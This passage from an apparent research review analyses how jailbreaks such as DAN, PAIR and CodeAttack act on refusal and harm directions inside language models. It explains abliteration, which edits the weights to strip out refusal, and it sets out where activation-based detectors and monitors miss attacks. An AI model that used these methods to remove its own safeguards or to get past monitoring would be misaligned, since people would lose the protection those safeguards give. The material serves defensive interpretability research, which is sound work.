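A detector also needs an error rate measured on many ordinary conversations as well as attacks, which neither the Haiku case study nor the head study provides. The case study suggests that a detector could miss the early part of a jailbreak, because there was almost no harm signal when Haiku wrote the hidden word, even though the jailbreak had already prevented an immediate refusal. The signal was strong later, but the same features are active when the model refuses a direct request, so a detector would also need evidence that the text complies. Even then, it would detect harmful compliance whether or not anyone had forced it.

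Another obstacle is the human effort required, which Anthropic estimated in 2025 at a few hours for analyzing a prompt of only tens of words. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since automated much of the interpretation. It groups neurons by what activates them and what they promote, then uses language models to write and score a description of each group. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it found groups responsible for a jailbreak that elicited harmful medical advice, and the researchers could use those groups to steer the model.

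*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares harmless prompts, failed attacks and successful ones in Llama-2-7B-chat. Memory limits confined its main analysis to the first six layers, but Deng and colleagues found the same model's most influential heads in much deeper layers. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds a detector from attribution graphs, but for mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its internal computation rather than for coerced text. It keeps the graphs compact by tracing only selected tokens of the reasoning. A detector for coerced text would need less computation if it monitored only the few features or heads that a graph had identified as important, but the differences between LLaMA and Qwen suggest that developers would have to identify them again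 for each model.

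## The refusal direction and what it can be used to read

A single direction in activation space takes much less work to find than safety heads or refusal features. It can be computed from a few hundred prompts and gives one number at any token. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Most later work on harm and refusal inside models builds on the paper's method.

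### Finding the direction and testing it

The method, difference-in-means, compares average activations. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens, the fixed formatting tokens between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply. At each layer and position they computed

r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless).

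Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector r̂, and the projection r̂·h measures how far a new activation h lies along it. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate direction. The researchers kept the candidate that best switched refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

Removal replaces each activation with

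h′ = h − r̂r̂ᵀh,

where r̂ᵀh is the same projection as r̂·h. Addition replaces it with h′ = h + r.

As an invented example, suppose activations had only two coordinates and averaged (5, 5) for harmful instructions and (2, 1) for harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The two averages project to 7 and 2. A new request at (4, 6) projects to 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2, so it looks like a harmful one. Removing the direction subtracts 7.2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (−0.32, 0.24), whose projection is zero. A harmless request at (3, 1) projects to 2.6. Adding r moves it to (6, 5), which projects to 7.6.

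Without any intervention, the 13 models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the direction was removed at every layer and position, they refused far fewer and wrote unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

Anyone with the weights can make the removal permanent by editing them, a practice known as abliteration. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, the edit raised the attack success rate for three Qwen models from 7–10% to 78–84%. For three Llama-2 models, the rate after the edit was 4–23% with their default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and 61–80% without it.

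General ability hardly changed. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics moved by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that this test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to topics that models refuse.

The direction therefore passes the causal test, and researchers can also remove it to check whether a model's reports about its own replies depend on it. It is less clear what the direction represents. The harmful instructions were also the ones that the models refused, so the difference between the averages mixes harmfulness with refusal, and the reply about yoga would fit either. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their name for the direction describes only its function, and that the direction might represent harm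 or danger.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead defines the direction by behaviour, subtracting the average activation for prompts that the model answered from the average for prompts that it refused. Refused and answered prompts still tend to be about different things, so the result can reflect topic as well as refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) encountered this problem when looking for the direction along which Qwen3-1.7B declines to answer for lack of knowledge. The raw difference between averages picked up the topic of the question and how current it was. A trained probe found a cleaner direction, which mainly promoted the opening words of such a reply. The ten tokens it promoted most were all versions of "as".

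### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues described their work as an existence proof and left open how best to extract the direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it caused refusals and removing it stopped them while leaving answers to harmless requests almost unchanged. The directions they found had fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the new one lowered it to 56.7.

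They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N, all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

form a cone. In every model they tested, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions could switch refusal off. Directions sampled from the larger cones were less reliable, and larger models supported cones of more dimensions.

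Perpendicular directions can still influence each other because each layer transforms the activations non-linearly. In one test, removing a perpendicular direction weakened the difference-in-means direction in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore called two directions independent only if removing either one left the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. They trained directions to meet this condition as closely as possible and still found several that affected refusal. Each additional direction was less effective on its own, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together prevented more refusals than removing the difference-in-means direction.

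A detector that reads one direction could therefore miss an attack that works through another. In one experiment, text added to the prompt suppressed an independent direction and got past refusal in 36% of cases. It is less certain that each direction belongs to a separate mechanism, because the researchers optimised all of them towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction.

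Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found a different kind of redundancy. They used sparse autoencoders to search for sets of features whose removal turned refusal into compliance. Many features in these sets were inactive on the original prompts (77 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,656 in Gemma-2-2B). When they removed only the active features, far fewer refusals turned into compliance. They concluded that the inactive features switch on to compensate when earlier ones are missing. A detector built on the features that are active during an ordinary refusal would miss these backup features.

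Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes separate directions for 11 sets of requests, including some that were incomplete, had no definite answer or asked for something the model could not do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same proportion, and mainly changed how the model worded the refusal. Removing the safety direction, however, eliminated most safety refusals, while the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

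The single-direction account of refusal describes the effects of steering more accurately than it describes what the model represents. A high reading along the direction might mean only that the model is about to ask for missing information. A detector could perhaps use such readings to detect when someone has forced the model to answer an unanswerable question, but a forced opinion about video games would probably not show up in them.

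### Harm and refusal at different token positions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, so that they could separate recognising harm from refusing. They read the activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens. They had noticed that models refused harmful instructions much less often when the template tokens after the instruction were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

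Zhao and colleagues examined harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the activation for each with those for typical refused harmful instructions and typical accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the instruction, accepted harmful instructions were closer to the typical harmful ones. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to the typical accepted ones. Refused harmless instructions showed the corresponding pattern. The first position therefore seems to encode whether the instruction is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it.

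Difference-in-means at the first position gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2 its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues. Adding either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, however, so counting refusals can't tell them apart. The researchers needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different words. They told the model what a user wanted and asked whether the request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". The results followed this pattern:

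| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (a cake) | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful (a bomb) | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction to the cake request made the model answer that the request could cause harm. A direction that only promoted refusal would have favoured "No". The unchanged "No" in the last column is weaker evidence, because "No" is a typical refusal word and a push towards refusal would produce it whatever the model had judged. The bomb request is more informative, because adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If that direction represented harm, the answer should have stayed at "Certainly".

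A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong summary objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting words that mean refusal in context. This fits the finding from Qwen3-1.7B that a direction for declining to answer mostly promotes an opening word. In both cases, the reading shows what the model is about to write but gives little evidence of why.

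The harmfulness direction is harder to measure reliably than the refusal direction because it is read at the end of the instruction, which may be a full stop, a question mark or a noun, whereas the prompt always ends in the same template token. If the harmful and harmless examples tend to end differently, the difference between their averages will partly reflect those endings. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, so a harm reading fitted to violent requests may work poorly on requests about fraud.

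The choice of layer matters too. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* found that the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and separated most clearly between layers 20 and 28. It found a similar structure in five model families.

### The gap between harm and refusal

With two separate readings, one can define conflict numerically. Let h₁ be the activation at the last token of the instruction and h₂ the activation at the end of the prompt, with û as the unit harmfulness direction and r̂ as the unit refusal direction. A simple score is

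conflict = z(û·h₁) − z(r̂·h₂),

where z puts both projections on a common scale by subtracting the average for harmless requests and dividing by their standard deviation.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ordinary request scores 0 for both harm and refusal, a plain harmful request scores 5 for both, and a jailbreak of the same harmful request scores 4 for harm and 1 for refusal. The refusal score alone barely distinguishes the jailbreak from the ordinary request, because the model is about to comply with both, and the harm score alone barely distinguishes it from the plain harmful request, which the model will refuse. The gap between the two scores is 3 for the jailbreak and 0 for the other two requests. Real jailbreaks differ in which of the two scores they suppress.

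Like Kwon's probe, this score cannot detect a prefill, because it is read before the inserted words. A harmful request with a prefilled reply would still score 5 on both scales, giving a gap of 0. The conflict in that case is between the high refusal reading and the compliant reply, so a detector would have to compare the reading with the text or look for conflict inside the reply.

Kwon searched activations from the reply for a direction that separates refusing from continuing, but found none that did so cleanly. He used a weak prefill that Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes continued and sometimes refused, and searched 29 layers and the first four generated positions. The best single direction had an AUROC of 0.727. Combining about 30 components raised this to about 0.84, but that figure is probably too high because there were only 70 examples. *HARC* extracted a refusal direction from replies by averaging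 activations over the first 32 tokens. However, it compared refusals with harmful answers, which use different words, so its direction may partly encode the text already written.

A large gap does not prove coercion either. A model that never learned to refuse might recognise harm and comply without any pressure, and the gap would still be large. Zhao and colleagues found that further training to accept harmful instructions changes a model's harm reading very little. After such training, nearly every harmful request could show a gap, and the pressure to comply would come from the model's weights. The score also requires a harmful request, so it would fail the harmless-coercion test.

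### Other languages, training runs and reasoning models

Researchers first demonstrated the refusal direction in English, as *Minionese* (2026) points out. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) removed the English direction while models answered harmful prompts in other languages, and also tried directions taken from three of those languages. It concluded that the direction is universal across languages in which a model already refuses reliably. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) examines languages with little training data, and counts a language as safety-aligned only if the model consistently refuses harmful prompts in it. If the model doesn't, a direction extracted from that language may be unreliable, because difference-in-means needs refusals to measure. When refusals are rare, the model's average activations on harmful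 and harmless prompts may differ mostly because of the prompts' subject matter.

Results may not carry over between training runs of the same design, either. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made two copies of each of 75 small pretrained models and gave every copy the same safety training, but with the examples in a different order for each copy in a pair. The rates at which models failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt correlated at 0.984 between copies of the same pretrained model, and at 0.811 between models that shared only their pretraining data. The study measured behaviour rather than directions, but its results are a good reason to retest a detector whenever a developer repeats pretraining.

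Reasoning models have refusal directions too. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extracted one from GPT-OSS at the end of the prompt and another from the instruction-trained version of OLMo-3. In both models, activations varied less along the refusal direction than along at least 90% of comparable random directions, so a method that considered only the largest patterns of variation would miss it. A direction computed from the same contrast in OLMo-3's base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the instruction-trained model's refusal direction. Safety training therefore seems to create most of the refusal direction.

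For a reasoning model, a reading at the end of the prompt comes before the chain of thought. The model may still move toward or away from refusing as it reasons, so a detector would probably need further readings during the chain of thought.

### Training that hides the refusal direction

Abliteration depends on a clear difference between two averages, so a developer can defend a model by making that difference small. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, did this at the bank J.P. Morgan Chase. They measured the separation along the refusal direction as

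d = (m₁ − m₀)² / (v₁ + v₀),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average projections of harmful and harmless prompts, and v₁ and v₀ are their variances. In the two-dimensional example above, the averages were 7 and 2. If both variances were 1, d would be 25/2 = 12.5. INSEP training drives d down, concentrating at each step on the prompts that are easiest to separate. Other parts of the training objective keep the model refusing harmful requests, including after a prefill, and answering harmless ones.

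The defended model still refused, and its refusals were much harder to remove. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing the difference-in-means direction gave a harm score (from 0 to 1) of 0.80 for the undefended model and 0.05 for the defended one, while the score on a general knowledge test stayed the same. Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, INSEP did better than six other defences on an average of safety, reply quality and knowledge.

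The same training would disable a detector that reads r̂·h. In Llama-3.2-1B, the AUROC along the refusal direction fell from 0.997 to 0.488, which is no better than chance. But a linear classifier that also accounted for how activations vary in other directions still reached 0.999, so someone who only wanted to flag harmful requests could refit a probe.

Brugere and colleagues conclude, however, that the direction this probe would use tracks the content of the prompt rather than refusal. Before INSEP training, it already separated the two kinds of prompt in the model's first layer, which is too early for any refusal decision. Removing it from the defended model gave a harm score of just 0.036, so the refusals must depend on something else in the model, which the study does not identify. A conflict score for this model would therefore have a usable measure of harm but not of refusal, and it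 would be high for every harmful request, including those the model was about to refuse.

These measurements come from one layer of one small model, with test prompts drawn from the same collections as the training prompts. When the researchers estimated the direction from a separate collection, its AUROC recovered to 0.65. They also did not try searching for directions by their effects, like the search by Wollschläger and colleagues, on a defended model. Such a search might find a refusal direction, which would help both attackers and detectors.

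*HARC* also changes these directions through training, but strengthens the link between them by training a model to activate harmfulness and refusal together on harmful input, both in the prompt and in the reply. This reduced the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 4.67. If the link holds, a successful attack has to suppress both readings, so a detector that looks for a gap between them would miss it.

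## Whether models still recognise harm while a jailbreak is working

Here, saying that a model recognises harm means only that its activations for harmful text differ consistently from those for harmless text. A score that compares this harm signal with a refusal signal can reveal a jailbreak only if the harm signal persists during the attack. Published results on this seem to conflict. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery) found that effective jailbreaks noticeably lower the harm signal.

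### A weaker harm signal at the end of the prompt

Ball and colleagues tested 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful prompts on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models are two versions of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B, which are old because the paper first appeared as a preprint in 2024, before its publication at the EACL conference in 2026. The researchers had ChatGPT turn each harmful question into a harmless one with mostly the same words, then used difference-in-means to find a harm direction. They then measured how closely a middle layer's activations at the end of a jailbreak prompt matched this direction.

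Successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal in most models, most strongly in Vicuna 13B and least in MPT 7B. But the size of the drop did not predict success. The largest drops came from two jailbreaks that hide the harmful request among harmless writing tasks, and one of these worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. On Qwen1.5 14B, a jailbreak that assigns the model an evil persona lowered the signal less but worked on 97% of requests. A model can evidently comply without losing much of the harm signal. Ball and colleagues describe their evidence for harm suppression as correlational.

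Ball and colleagues measured the harm signal at the tag that closes the user's instruction. They acknowledge that Arditi and colleagues had linked activations there to the decision to refuse. Some of the drop in the harm signal may therefore be a drop in refusal, which one would expect from any successful jailbreak. Adding the harm direction to harmless questions made the models refuse, but this doesn't distinguish harm from refusal, because Zhao and colleagues later showed that adding either direction has that effect. When Ball and colleagues computed the direction from all the tokens of each question, the drop was smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

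Their interventions have the same ambiguity. For each type of jailbreak, they computed the average change in activations it caused, then subtracted this change while the model answered prompts that used other types. On average, no more than 14% of previously successful jailbreaks still worked, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Different jailbreaks clearly have something in common inside these models, but it could be a weaker harm signal, a weaker refusal signal or both.

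### Three attacks with different effects

The 2026 paper *HARC*, by Chua, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft, measures harm and refusal at the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues did. Its main analysis compares three jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B at layer 27 of 32, where the harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. DAN gives the model a persona without rules, PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request until it works, and CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task.

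| Input | Harm signal on the prompt | Refusal signal on the prompt | Signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | Both high |
| DAN | High | Suppressed | Both high |
| PAIR | Below zero | High | Both high |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Both low |

Both findings can therefore hold within a single model, although they appear to conflict. Tests on DAN alone would suggest that the model still recognises harm during a jailbreak, while tests on CodeAttack alone would suggest that it does not. The gap between the harm and refusal scores would be large for DAN, close to zero for CodeAttack and negative for PAIR, so a detector that relied on a large positive gap on the prompt would catch only DAN.

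PAIR is the hardest case to explain because the model complies even though the refusal signal is high. This result does not fit the paper's own general statement that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. The choice of layer may partly account for the mismatch. Arditi and colleagues chose a layer where changing the refusal direction changed whether the model refused, whereas Chua and colleagues chose layers where the harm and refusal directions separate cleanly. A high reading at a layer chosen for clean separation does not necessarily mean that the model will refuse.

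The pattern was also less clear in Qwen-2.5-7B, where DAN and PAIR prompts both had moderate to high readings for harm and refusal, and CodeAttack prompts overlapped with harmless ones.

Chua and colleagues computed a separate harm direction for replies by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless answers from its average on harmful ones. Replies to DAN and PAIR jailbreaks scored about as high on this direction as replies to plain harmful requests. The researchers concluded that the model recognises harmful content as it writes, even when it did not recognise the request as harmful. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for making a bomb became strongly active only after its reply had restated the task.

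Two details of the measurement make these readings harder to use. Chua and colleagues plotted each type of reply at the token where its signal peaked, but a monitor could not identify that token in advance. The high refusal readings are also surprising. The researchers computed the refusal direction for replies by subtracting harmful answers from refusals, so a harmful answer should score low on it. In Qwen, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.69 with the harm direction at layer 27, so a shift of 10 units purely along the harm direction would also raise the refusal reading by 6.9 units. In Llama the similarity was 0.27, so the same shift would raise it by only 2.7. In a separate analysis of CodeAttack across layers, Llama's average refusal reading in the reply was below zero from layer 24 onwards, so only the harm signal clearly returned.

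### Training a model to link harm with refusal

If attacks work because recognised harm fails to trigger refusal, the training that Chua and colleagues used to link the two signals should stop them. For each harmful example, the training objective included a penalty

max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_refusal),

where each p is the cosine similarity between the model's activation and the corresponding direction. The penalty disappears only when both similarities reach 0.5. For harmless examples, any similarity above zero incurred a penalty. The researchers applied these penalties to prompts and replies, trained the model on examples of refusals, and added a term that kept its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

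They then tried four attacks, including PAIR and CodeAttack but not DAN. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully complies), and the researchers converted the average rating to a scale from 0 to 1, using (rating − 1)/4. They call the result an attack success rate, although it measures average severity rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. This score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 for Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 for Qwen. Llama also refused fewer harmless but alarming-sounding requests (3.5%, down from 10.9%), so it had not simply learned to refuse more.

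The results for individual attacks partly support the explanation. For Llama, training cut PAIR's score from 0.470 to 0.060, but CodeAttack's only from 0.350 to 0.290. Activations for CodeAttack still resembled those for harmless text after training, in both the prompt and the reply. Chua and colleagues explain that their method strengthens an existing harm signal, and that CodeAttack leaves little of it to strengthen. CodeAttack was also the main remaining weakness in Llama-3.1-70B, where training cut its score from 0.688 to 0.242 and brought the other three attacks' scores below 0.01.

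They also trained versions of Llama with parts of the objective missing. The average score over three attacks was 0.233 without the penalties that link harm and refusal and 0.120 with them, so the link improves on ordinary refusal training. The version with penalties only on the reply had the lowest CodeAttack score, 0.220, as expected if harm becomes recognisable only there. But the version with penalties only on the prompt scored 0.270, also better than the full method's 0.290, even though CodeAttack prompts had almost no harm signal to link. Each version was trained only once, so the differences may be noise. Someone with access to the weights could also easily remove the protection by training on about 160 harmful examples.

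### Attention heads that attacks suppress and heads that stay active

A harm or refusal reading is the sum of contributions from many parts of the model, so the total can be low while some parts still contribute. As an invented example, suppose five attention heads each add 2 to a refusal reading, for a total of 10. If an attack changes two of the contributions to −3 and the other three to 3, the total falls to 3, even though three heads now push towards refusal more strongly than before.

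In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) found this kind of split in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. From about 10,000 attack attempts, they kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken one, which left 176 pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2. They took the refusal direction from a middle layer and traced it back through earlier layers to estimate how much each attention head contributed to it at the end of the prompt.

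To compare a head's contributions for two kinds of input, they computed the overlap of the two distributions:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx.

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. In Llama-3, 118 of the 416 heads examined had an overlap below 0.5 between harmful and harmless requests. Under attack, 80 of these kept roughly the same distribution, 21 (mostly in layers 0–3) contributed less to refusal, and 17 (mostly in layers 5–12) contributed more. Llama-2 showed a similar division.

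There is strong evidence that the suppressed heads matter. When Yin and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction from the outputs of eight such heads during plain harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from about zero to 95.0% for Llama-3 and 81.6% for Llama-2. Doing the same to about 20 randomly chosen heads produced rates of only 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing the eight heads is therefore enough to cause compliance in these two models, although the researchers note that real attacks may also work in other ways. In Llama-3-70B, suppressing eight heads made almost no difference, and it took about 40 to pass 95%.

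The search also stopped at the layer that supplied the refusal direction, which was layer 14 in Llama-2. Deng and colleagues found Llama-2's most influential heads in deeper layers, so the list of heads is probably incomplete.

The importance of the strengthened heads is less certain. When Yin and colleagues suppressed them during attacks, average activation in the middle layers fell by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. This shows the heads help sustain the signal. The researchers did not measure whether the models then complied more readily, so the signal may have had little influence on the reply.

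The surviving signal is also weaker than the word "robust" suggests. Under attack, average activation was 56% of its level for plain harmful requests in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3. These figures may still overstate recognition because the average ignores signs, so a head that the attack pushed strongly against refusal would also raise it.

### Causes that differ from prompt to prompt

Averages over many jailbreaks can hide differences between individual prompts. Kumar and Ahuja therefore looked for the smallest set of changes to a model's sparse autoencoder features that would make it refuse a particular jailbreak prompt. They drew on 10,800 prompts from 35 jailbreak methods.

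Their method compares the jailbreak prompt with the plain request that the model refused. It selects one feature at one token of the jailbreak prompt and sets it to its value in the plain request:

h′ = h_j − vvᵀh_j + vvᵀh_o.

Here h_j is the activation for the jailbreak prompt, h_o is the matching activation for the plain request, and v is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The method estimates which change would bring the model's prediction for the first word of its reply closest to its prediction for the plain request. It makes that change, then recalculates and chooses another. Llama-3.1-8B needed an average of 6 to 8 changes in its early layers before its reply began the same way as the refusal. Three other models needed 9 to 12, mostly in later layers. Two earlier methods, which average over tokens and choose all their changes at once, usually failed even with 20 changes.

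Kumar and Ahuja examined one jailbreak in detail, a prompt that told Llama to act in a privileged developer mode. Two changes at layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that is active after harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature associated with requests for computer code. This jailbreak therefore seems to have weakened the model's internal signal of harm and made the request look like ordinary programming.

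The harm feature in the case study was weak, whereas *HARC* found that DAN, another persona attack on the same model, left the harm signal intact. But the two measured harm at different tokens. *HARC* read it at the end of the instruction, and the case study read it at a template token after the instruction, where models represent refusal more clearly than harm. The two results are compatible if persona attacks leave recognition in place at the instruction but prevent it from reaching the point where the reply begins.

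The paper interprets the changes for only one prompt, so it is unclear how much the causes vary. Some of its results suggest that the changes are less specific than they appear. The method worked about as well when the researchers paired the tokens of the two prompts at random. They tentatively suggest that almost any token of a harmful request carries a general safety signal. If so, the method could restore refusal by copying in that signal without identifying what the jailbreak had changed. At layer 3, the last of five changes that restored refusal in the case study strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. The researchers suspect they misinterpreted that feature.

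The method also uses the first word to represent the whole reply. In 10% of the Llama pairs, the jailbroken answer began with the same word as the refusal, so the method had almost nothing to correct.

### How far attack type, position and layer explain the disagreement

The type of attack accounts for much of the disagreement, and some attacks do not fit the *HARC* account, in which the model recognises harm again in its reply. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) studied Crescendo, which leads a model towards harmful content over several turns. By the last turn, the model's activations for its own harmful reply were closer to those for harmless text than to those for harmful text. The earlier conversation had changed how the model represented the content, so a monitor that relied on the harm signal in the reply would probably miss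 the harmful content.

A reasoning model's recognition of harm can also fade as it writes. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) tracked one harmful request through the chain of thought of s1.1-7B. In the fifth and sixth sentences, the activations indicated that the model recognised the harm. By the twentieth, the harm signal had weakened, a compliance signal had grown, and the model went on to answer. A detector that read only the end of the reasoning would detect less conflict than one that read all of it.

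Whether a model retrained to comply still recognises harm depends on how it was retrained. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) asked retrained Qwen and Llama models to judge harmful requests that they would now carry out. Models retrained by reinforcement learning still rated the requests as serious policy violations that a safe assistant should refuse. Models retrained on example answers largely lost that judgement. Removing the refusal direction hardly changed Llama's ratings but lowered Qwen's somewhat. These are the models' stated judgements rather than readings of their activations, but they confirm that a model can comply with a request while still recognising it as harmful.

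A persona attack can appear to preserve or weaken recognition of harm depending on the token position at which recognition is measured. Token position also offers a partial explanation of the drop that Ball and colleagues found. The choice of layer appears to matter less. In *HARC*, DAN prompts activated Llama's harm direction from layer 12 to layer 28, and PAIR prompts had negative harm readings in nearly every layer, so choosing a different layer would not have reversed either result.

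An informal study suggests that late layers may still matter in larger models. Hoffend (2025), a student researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, tested Llama-3.1-70B with 300 sets of prompts. Each set had a base request, a variant and a harmless paraphrase of the base. At each layer, he measured how much further the variant was from the base than the paraphrase was. For ordinary harmful variants, this difference peaked at layers 75–77 of 80 and fell by only 6% to 13% before the output. For 60 jailbreak variants, it peaked at layer 66 and fell by 51%.

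One reading is that the model recognises the jailbreak and later layers override that recognition. Hoffend lists other possible explanations: the unusual format of jailbreak prompts, a switch to treating the prompt as an ordinary instruction, or the resolution of uncertainty about odd text. He had no harmless prompts in jailbreak format to test these against. In his one printed jailbreak example, the base and the variant make the same harmful request, but the variant adds a fake system instruction. The measurement for that example therefore reflects the effect of the added instruction and cannot show whether the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

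### Recognising harm without opposing it

A harm signal that persists throughout a reply may still show only that the model is processing harmful text. When measured on the prompt, the signal does not distinguish coercion from harmful content, since an undisguised harmful request produces a high reading before the model refuses.

The signal in the reply is harder to test. In *HARC*'s printed examples, the harmful answer starts explaining how to make a bomb, and the harmless one recommends books on Roman history. A direction computed from pairs like this will respond to the content of the text, whoever wrote it. The harmful answers also came from a model whose refusal direction the researchers had removed, so the comparison includes no harmful text that a model wrote without being coerced. If a jailbroken reply resembles these answers, we learn only that it is harmful, which a classifier could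 detect from the text alone.

A stronger experiment would place the same harmful passage in a jailbroken reply, in a document that the user asks the model to classify, and in a reply from a model that never learned to refuse. If the signal were equally strong in all three, it would track the passage's content. The signal could count as a sign of coercion only if it were consistently different in the jailbroken reply.

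The heads that Yin and colleagues found to be stronger under attack may respond more to the attack's disguise than to the harm in the request. On average, the words of the harmful request affected these heads about as much as they affected the suppressed heads. The two groups differed in how they responded to the words that the attack had added, which lowered the suppressed heads' contributions by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised those of the strengthened heads by about as much. That might make the strengthened heads useful for detecting jailbreaks, but one would first need to test how they respond to a harmless request in the same disguise.

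Recognising harm also doesn't amount to internal conflict unless that recognition pushes the model towards a different output. The training experiment in *HARC* shows that developers can give the harm signal more influence over refusal, but not how much influence it had during the original attacks. The signal might have pushed towards refusal and been outweighed, or later layers might have barely used it.

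A harm signal can still be useful for moderation. Yin and colleagues built a detector that averages the strongest readings from a large set of heads at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. Across ten collections of harmful and harmless prompts, it scored 0.888 on Llama-3-8B, against 0.880 for WildGuard, a separate model trained for moderation. Using Llama-3's own refusals as the detector gave 0.797. The improvement over the model's own refusals was much larger for Gemma-2B, from 0.470 to 0.853, but the detector scored only 0.752 on Llama-2-7B.

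Like Kwon's probe, the detector identifies harmful requests rather than coercion. False alarms are also a serious problem on difficult cases. The Llama-3-8B version wrongly flagged 58% of harmless requests chosen because safety systems tend to reject them, while the model itself refused 67%.

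## Rising uncertainty when the reply is not the model's own

A harm signal can reveal a conflict only when the request is harmful, so it would miss a model forced to praise blockbuster games. G. and Lindsey studied a model's confidence about its next token, a signal without this restriction. Post-trained models are unusually confident when continuing their own text and less confident when continuing someone else's.

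Two quantities matter here. Entropy describes the model's prediction before the next token appears. Surprise describes the token that then appears, and depends on the probability p that the model had given it:

S = −log p.

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy is 0.39 nats, compared with 1.09 for probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. In the first case, the likely token has a surprise of about 0.1 nats, and each of the others has a surprise of 3.0. If the model picks its own tokens according to these probabilities, the average surprise is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 3.0, or about 0.39, which is the same as the entropy. Text from another source need not follow the model's probabilities, so its average surprise can be much higher than the entropy.

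### Lower entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey report in their summary that a model's entropy on its own text is a third to a quarter of its entropy on other text. The speaker's role also contributes to such gaps. In simulated conversations, five post-trained models had lower entropy on the assistant's turns than on the user's turns.

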